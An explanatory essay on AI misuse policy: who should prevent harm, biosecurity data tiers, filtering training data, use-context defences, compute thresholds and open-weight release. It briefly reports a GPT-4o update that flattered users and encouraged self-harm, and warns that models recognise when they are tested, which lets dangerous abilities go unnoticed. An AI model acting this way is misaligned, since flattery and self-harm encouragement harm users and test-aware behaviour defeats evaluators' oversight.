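A mould that grows on wheat in the field can leave a poison in bread. Poisoned bread is a food safety problem even though the poison was already in the wheat. The miller may be able to test for it most cheaply, because grain from hundreds of farms passes through one mill, and the law may hold the baker responsible if a customer falls ill.

In law, the "least cost avoider" is the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. This need not be the party at the source of the harm. Suppose, for example, that criminals use a model to turn published material into attacks that cost society $100 million a year. The publisher could withdraw the material, the developer could filter it out of the training data, or the suppliers of what an attacker needs could screen their customers.

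| Who acts | Harm prevented | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | $50m | $80m | −$30m |
| Developer | $40m | $5m | $35m |
| Suppliers | $60m | $20m | $40m |
| Developer and suppliers | $76m | $25m | $51m |

The publisher is the source of the material, but withdrawing it would cost honest readers more than it saved everyone else. The developer can prevent each dollar of harm at the lowest cost. Screening is still worth adding, since it stops 60% of the $60 million in harm that the filter lets through. The figures don't determine who should pay. The criminals are to blame for the attacks, but a legislature could still make the developer reimburse the suppliers for part of what they spend.

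A danger that lay in the training data would still be an AI safety problem if the term covers how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. People at the company that built the model also chose the data. Some people use "AI safety" to mean only alignment, the effort to make a model act on people's intentions and values. In that narrower sense, the problem would fall outside AI safety, because keeping dangerous text out of a training set is a different job.

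### Controlling what gets published

People tried to stop dangerous information at its source before chatbots existed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any description of bomb-making online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions, according to Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

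Current proposals for biology are much narrower. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, compare them to the rules that already limit access to patients' records. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

- Level 0 is nearly all biological data, which would stay open.
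- Level 1 is data that would teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Providers would log who used it.
- Level 2 covers traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. Users would have to prove their identity.
- Level 3 covers traits such as how easily a virus spreads, for families likely to infect people. Users would need approval for each use.
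- Level 4 is data on variants that are more dangerous than known natural strains, from families likely to cause human pandemics. It would have the strictest controls, including screening in advance.

At the top two levels, researchers would run their programs on the data within a secure computer system and take away only results that someone had checked. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, which would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants.

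The controls would apply only to new data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, says that trying to withdraw data already online would probably fail and could harm public health work that relies on it. She thinks controls are still worthwhile because most of the data that future biological models will need does not exist yet. She says it is an open question how broad the restrictions must be to work.

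Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that the five levels might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, such as studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but that exception helps only after officials have recognised the outbreak.

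The levels also rest on the assumption, stated openly by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, that data gives a model abilities closely related to the information it contains. They expect laboratory measurements of what viruses do to matter most. But they note that some models predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and say they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise that well from limited kinds of data.

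Each level above 0 is also defined by ability, and covers data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system to learn" certain things. To find out whether a dataset belongs at one of these levels, someone has to train models with and without it and compare what they can do. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues ask for such experiments. They also criticise the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in older research rules as vague, and want the Board to replace it with objective criteria such as virus family and quantity of data.

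This is the most developed plan for treating the data as the problem, and its supporters present it as a way to reduce the risks of AI. They accept much of the data-based account but don't draw the objection's conclusion.

### Choosing the training data as a safety measure

Developers can also leave published material out of their own training sets. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a 2023 proposal, urges them to exclude material on computer attacks and biological weapons. It argues that this material is narrow and easy for a classifier to detect, that most legitimate users would never miss it, and that a rule excluding it would be a good first test of regulating training data. It acknowledges that the exclusion would not solve alignment, remove every risk from the next few generations of models or do much about superintelligence.

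One reader objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code, and that hurried programmers would use it anyway. The author answered that safe programming requires knowing common mistakes but not methods of attack, so developers could keep material on those mistakes in the data. Another reader worried that the proposal would distract people from an AI able to learn hacking from scratch. The author expected other dangers to come before models that could look up or invent the missing knowledge, so filtering would gain time. Models now routinely search the web. GPT-6 Astra can also develop new ways to exploit flaws, though nobody has shown that it could do so without having learned from security material.

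Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat the choice of training data as one of three layers of capability control. They distinguish capability control, which sets hard limits on what anyone can get a model to do, from alignment. The other two layers are changing what the model learns from the data and putting safeguards around the finished system, such as filters on its answers. Siddiqui and colleagues consider no layer sufficient alone.

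Siddiqui and colleagues are also less optimistic about filtering. The 2023 proposal assumed that a filter could miss a moderate share of the hazardous documents and still work, but they say that developers must identify almost all the data behind an ability, and that nobody yet knows how to trace abilities to data reliably. The experiments on labelling errors support this view, since even slightly worse labels made filters much less effective. If unwanted abilities remain, the developer has to adjust the data and retrain the model, at great expense.

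### Safety in the setting of use

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that danger lies in the data or the model. They argue that most questions about misuse cannot be answered without knowing who is using the model, for what, and with what defences in place.

The main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or file. The message might mention an urgent deadline and ask a colleague to look at an attachment. Nothing in the message is malicious, because the harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing such messages only by refusing to write emails. Filtering the training data wouldn't solve the problem either, since a model can learn to write a phishing email from ordinary office mail.

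They find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about biology in general. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories, then add the misleading context himself. According to research they cite, true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where an attacker uses the output. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor still want outside groups to test models, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, because developers have little incentive to look hard for misuse that they can't prevent.

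They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material, which a model should always refuse to produce. They originally also listed sexual images made without a person's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented, so it could only refuse all sexual images. Many developers accept that loss, although no one would accept a model that refused to write emails. So the exception depends partly on how many legitimate uses a refusal would block, and the case for building one into the model is stronger when it would block fewer.

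Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), makes a similar point about safety measures generally. Some belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use, and he thinks blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful. For example, a model that designs viral proteins has far fewer ordinary uses than one that writes emails, so its developer knows much more in advance about the setting in which it will be used.

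The phishing argument is also a little weaker than it was in 2024, when a model typically wrote the message and a person did the rest. An agent that writes the message, builds the fake website and sends the link has the whole fraud in its context. The argument still applies when a careful criminal divides the work among several accounts or models, which remains possible.

A bigger difficulty is that downstream defences, such as repairing software, take time. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor cited work that found open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview was finding flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them. Maintainers had time to make repairs only because Anthropic restricted access to the model. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in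 the short run. They still prefer to spend on resilience, such as security testing for hospitals and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

The two essays differ on responsibility, but their positions are compatible, since a law can make a company pay for damage without restricting what it releases. The later essay opposes restrictions on what companies release, arguing that the companies are "not directly responsible" for what criminals do. The earlier one says that developers morally ought to bear some of the costs of misuse because they profit from beneficial use, but that no legal tool makes them do so. As a start, Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

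Others spread responsibility more widely. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack. Even Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is dismissive of catastrophe talk, holds that governments and the creators of AI must account for its real risks.

### Rules about data and rules about ability

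Governments and companies have written rules of both kinds. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and token. A protein model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would therefore need about

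6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

Under the rule, a developer would have had to report the model even after removing every virus from its training data. The rule selected models for attention by the type of data they were trained on, not by how hazardous that data was.

| Rule | What brings it into play | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower US reporting limit | 10²³ operations, mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
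| Biosecurity Data Levels | Type of new pathogen data | Proposal |
| Developers' danger thresholds | What a model can do, or might be able to do | In use, mostly voluntary |
| EU AI Act, duty to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models | Normally 10²⁵ operations | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, duty to publish safety plans and risk assessments | 10²⁶ operations and a large developer | In force since January 2026 |
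| New York's RAISE Act, similar duties | Large developers of frontier models | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Most frontier AI companies now have danger thresholds. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that twelve companies published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state laws with similar federal duties. The bill would require developers to measure dangers, but as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2*, it doesn't require them to keep the risk of a catastrophe below any particular level.

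In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi finds the same gap in the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump in autumn 2026. He writes that it largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

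Panjabi contrasts this with a case from 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would trigger emergency action. The data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised against alerting the president. For AI, he proposes setting triggers and pairing each with a specific response. One trigger would be evidence that someone without advanced training had used a model to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert. One response, wider screening of DNA orders, depends partly on a Senate bill that he says has not moved since January.

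Capability-based rules also depend on tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Another weakness is that the laws use computing power to decide which models to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor call the threshold of 10²⁶ operations rather arbitrary. The protein model in the example used less than 1/800 of that amount, and the European duties cover only general-purpose models. The revoked American rule would have covered the protein model.

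Data-based rules miss dangers that come from practice tasks, tools or combinations of harmless material. They also do little to stop an attacker who already has the data. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report which concludes that limits on access might stop an individual with few resources but not a state, so governments also need ways to detect an attack while it is being prepared.

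Rules on data have the advantage that they can apply early. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a report by the US National Academies treats biological data as the leading indicator of what AI will soon be able to do. Some people would use both kinds of rule. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes an NTI plan from January 2026 that grades biological AI tools by risk and gives only suitable users access to the riskier ones. The NTI plan complements the plan to grade data.

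Rules for biological research have recently shifted from lists towards judging experiments by what they might lead to. A US policy of July 2026 does this instead of relying on a limited list of pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. Such a rule can cover a pathogen that nobody thought to list, but the people who apply it must use more judgement.

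### Why open weights make the data matter more

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can filter answers, close suspicious accounts and withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people already had copies. Anyone with a copy can also switch off the filters around it, and nobody can centrally monitor how the model is used.

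Open release therefore removes one of the three layers that Siddiqui and colleagues describe, the safeguards around the system. Fine-tuning can undo much of what developers added to the model itself. Knowledge that the model never acquired is harder to add, because the user has to find it and train the model on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's monitoring requirement doesn't help much either when the user hosts the model. Apart from downstream defences, the developer's choices before release matter most, and the choice of data is one of the few that a user can't reverse by changing a setting.

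American rules can't impose that choice on everyone. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. He cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Moonshot did remove security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it did so voluntarily.

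Controlling the data at its source would affect every developer who needs it, but only if other countries with major laboratories adopted similar rules. It would also protect the precautions that careful developers take. Jassi Pannu, who helped to write both papers on data levels, told Axios that some developers have left virus data out of their models, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). But if the data is public, other people can fine-tune the models on it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues therefore argue that controlling such data would make it safer to release models openly. That protection comes too late for sequences that are already public, as Maiwald and colleagues showed when they cheaply reversed the filtering of their protein models.
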